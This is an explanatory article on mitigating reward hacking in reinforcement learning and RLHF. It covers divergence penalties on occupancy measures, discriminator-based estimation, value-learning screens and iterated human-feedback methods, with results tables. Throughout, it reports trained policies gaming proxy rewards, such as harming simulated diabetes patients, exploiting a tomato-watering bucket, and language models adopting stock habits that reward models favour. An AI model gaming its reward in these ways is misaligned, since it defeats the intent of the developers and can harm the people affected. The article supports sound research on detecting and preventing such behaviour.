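Suppose an agent has a 0.01% chance per step of leaving a safe region for good, and training raises this to 1%. The probability rises by less than one percentage point, and the KL divergence between the old and new choices is only 0.036 per step. But after 100 steps, about 63% of runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) have left the region, up from 1%, and the agent spends 37% of those steps outside, up from 0.5%.

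Something similar happened in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy reward included the cost of insulin. The trained policy tended to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising a policy for making different choices from the base policy can't guarantee in general that a better penalised proxy reward means a better true reward. For KL and a broad class of similar divergences, however the penalty scales, they construct an environment in which a policy beats the base policy on the penalised proxy but earns less true reward. The agent doubles an already tiny chance of moving from a state with high true reward to one with high proxy reward, where it stays. This raises the second state's share of the time spent in the two states from a half to about two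 thirds.

### A guarantee based on visits

Let μ_π(s, a) and μ₀(s, a) be the occupancy measures of the new and the base policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ [μ_π(s, a) − μ₀(s, a)]² / μ₀(s, a)

where the sum is over all states and actions. It is zero if the two measures are the same, and large if the new policy often visits something the base policy seldom visits. If the new policy goes only where the base policy sometimes goes, then

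[J_π(R) − J₀(R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × ( [J_π(P) − J₀(P)] / σ_P − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

The left side is the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations. The right side contains the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for changes in which states the agent visits.

The proof first rescales both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy then leaves the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the base policy, this part has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r², so a change in visits can raise its average by at most √(1 − r²) times √χ². If the average proxy reward rises by more than that, the average true reward must have risen too.

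Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the penalty is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the true reward rises by at least 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the penalty is 1.8 and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. In the safe-region example, χ² is about 27 even if we distinguish only inside from outside, so the proxy would have to rise by more than 3.1 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee an improvement.

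A weaker correlation reduces the improvement the theorem can guarantee, despite the factor 1/r. For a given χ², the largest guaranteed improvement is 0.5 × √χ² when r is 0.8 and 0.21 × √χ² when r is 0.4. In some environments, no policy makes the right side positive, even though a policy could improve both rewards. Maximising the right side still prevents reward hacking, because the base policy gives a value of zero.

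*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tightens the bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with r. In the example with χ² = 4, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.41.

### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

Nobody can list all the states of a traffic simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a second network called a discriminator. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

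1. The program collects runs from the current policy and from the base policy.
2. It trains the discriminator to tell which policy each state-action pair came from. With perfect training, the output is log(μ_π/μ₀), so the program can calculate the ratio μ_π/μ₀.
3. It estimates χ² as the average of μ_π/μ₀ − 1 over the current policy's own pairs.
4. It subtracts (λ/√χ²) × μ_π/μ₀ from the proxy reward of each pair. The theorem suggests a penalty weight of λ = σ_P √(1 − r²).
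5. It updates the policy with PPO on this adjusted reward.

The method depends on the quality of the discriminator. Liu and colleagues found that the original version updated it too little, so the trained policy still visited states and actions that the base policy never visited. More discriminator training greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator detected no such visits, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones.

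### Results in four settings

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic and glucose simulators, in a simulated pandemic where the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and in a language model. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. These are the median true rewards over five runs (higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands):

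| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Penalty on choices, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Penalty on choices, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Penalty on visits to state-action pairs, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as for choices |
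| Penalty on visits to state-action pairs, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as for choices |
| Penalty on visits to states only, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | same as for choices |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in every environment. In the glucose simulator, penalising changes in which states the agent visited recovered most of the improvement from training on the true reward, while penalising changes in its choice of actions recovered none of it. In the pandemic simulator, penalising changes in visited states also worked better than penalising changes in actions, but still fell far short of training on the true reward.

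The table shows each method at its best penalty weight, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that developers can't do that in practice. But penalties on visits worked over a wider range of weights, so they may be safer for a developer who has to guess.

### When the state contains the whole text

For language models, the two kinds of penalty are much more similar. If the whole answer counts as one action, training can't change which states are visited, so the divergence between visits equals the average divergence between choices.

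If each token counts as an action, the KL divergences still agree, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. But the penalty on choices then has to be summed over all the tokens in the answer. In the safe-region example, 0.036 per step adds up to about 2.3 over a run of 100 steps, which is no longer small.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to diverge when models use tools or hold long conversations. That depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes every tool output, each output has the same probability under both policies, given the same preceding text and action. These probabilities cancel in the ratio μ_π/μ₀, so the KL divergences are still equal. They can differ if a researcher measures visits more coarsely, for example by which files exist on a machine. A penalty on whole texts would then be stricter, because it also discourages rewording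 that leaves the files unchanged.

The choice of divergence also matters, because χ² does more than KL to discourage text that the original model would hardly ever write. If the new model writes an answer 1,000 times as often as the original did, KL weights that answer by log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, while χ² weights it by 999. In the experiment, χ² had a small advantage over KL, at 16.94 against 16.81, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27.

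### Hacks that no penalty weight can exclude

Any penalty for moving away from the base policy also discourages good behaviour that differs from it. Suppose the base policy earns 10 on the proxy, a policy the designers would like earns 20, and a hack earns 100. The divergence from the base policy is 2 for the wanted policy and 5 for the hack. If the penalty is λ times the divergence, the wanted policy beats the base policy only when λ is below 5 and beats the hack only when λ is above 80/3 ≈ 26.7, so no value of λ makes the wanted policy score highest.

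In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for this problem in four small gridworlds. In each, they trained a safe base policy, a hacking policy and a policy that maximised the true reward. They then calculated whether any positive weight λ would rank the true-reward policy above the other two. The table gives the percentage of ten random seeds in which such a weight existed. The first column shows how they turned the learned action values into probabilities, either by smoothly favouring higher values or by taking the best action with 5% random exploration.

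| Action probabilities | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Smooth | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best action, 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Best action, 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The objection is sound, but the test is narrow because it ranks only three finished policies. Training with a penalty could produce a fourth that improves on the base policy without hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17 in their own version of the tomato-watering task by using a χ² penalty on visits. The test's results also depend heavily on how values are turned into probabilities.

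The alternative that Opryshko and colleagues propose, modification-considering value learning, screens experiences before the agent learns from them:

1. The agent first trains on data that contain no hacks, and learns to predict rewards and values from them.
2. When a new reward differs enough from the prediction, the program copies the agent twice. It trains both copies for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
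3. It runs both copies and scores them with the agent's current predictions.
4. If the copy that used the experience scores at least as well, the experience joins the training data. Otherwise the program discards it and resets the environment.

In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty button at the bottom gives 5 points per press. A copy of the agent that learns from this reward keeps pressing the button and moves the box down. The agent's current predictions, which come from data without the button, give that behaviour a low score, so the program rejects the experience.

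The method did about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Much of the protection came from the clean starting data, since freezing the first reward predictions, with no screening, was enough in five of the seven tasks.

If the predicted return of each copy is within ε of its true return, accepting an experience lowers true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. But this requires accurate predictions in the states that the changed copies reach, which is the original problem. In Tomato Watering, the agent can reach a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, and the method worked only when the researchers supplied a model of the environment that the bucket didn't fool. The method also can't reject a hack that the starting data already reward.

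### Collecting new judgements

Instead of keeping the policy near the states where someone has checked the reward, developers can check it in the new ones. For language models, a common way to do this is iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback. One round goes like this:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. People choose the better answer.
3. Developers train a new reward model on these choices. If it gives the two answers scores A and B, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(B − A)), so a lead of one point means 73%.
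4. They train the policy to raise the new model's score, then start again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds on a small language model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance, provided the policy restarted from the original model each time. This held even when the proxy reward model used only the latest round's comparisons, so the improvement didn't come just from more data.

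Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after four. Policies that continued training from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from earlier hacking, partly because their entropy had fallen. New comparisons can therefore correct the reward model without repairing a policy already trained on the old one.

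*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the designers' proxy reward and learns a correction to it. Each round compares runs of the current policy with runs of a reference policy. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, training mainly lowers the reward of the worse run. On several reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the other methods and needed far fewer comparisons. The judgements were again simulated, so neither study tests how well people judge unfamiliar behaviour.

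Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on reward models built from human preferences, one for counselling replies and one for short stories. The scores from the reward models kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and a writing benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Retraining the reward model on the behaviours the researchers had found didn't prevent reward hacking.

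Their own method leaves the reward model as it is and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers and describes any bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. A third model then checks every new answer for these habits, and the answer loses half a point for each one found. The final benchmark scores were 3.80 and 60.5. But the penalties come late, because a habit has to appear before the second model can describe it. The habit of starting answers with "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until a penalty for it took effect.

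### What new judgements miss

People can judge only the behaviour they are shown, which depends largely on the policy. Suppose a reward model scores three kinds of answer 5, 8 and 3, while people would score them 5, 2 and 9. The policy moves to the second kind. Once people's ratings correct that score, the policy moves to the first kind, which the reward model already scores correctly. Nobody sees the third kind, which is the best, so its score stays too low. As in the hot stove effect, this process corrects overestimates but can leave underestimates in place.

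Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that comparing only the current policy with the reference policy may not be enough. Their algorithm can instead compare the two most different policies among those that could still be the best given the judgements so far. They prove that this version learns efficiently, but only for problems with a limited number of states and a return that is a simple function of known features.

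Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Baldo and colleagues sample two answers to each of 16 prompts and keep a new penalty only if the habit it targets appears on at least two of the prompts. If a habit occurs in one answer in a thousand, there is about a 2% chance that any of the 40 checks in a training run would meet this condition. More samples would help detect habits the policy already has, but wouldn't show what it would do in states it hasn't reached. Someone has to put the policy in those states before judges can assess its behaviour there. The judges then have to recognise what is wrong, which is harder if the policy has already influenced their views.
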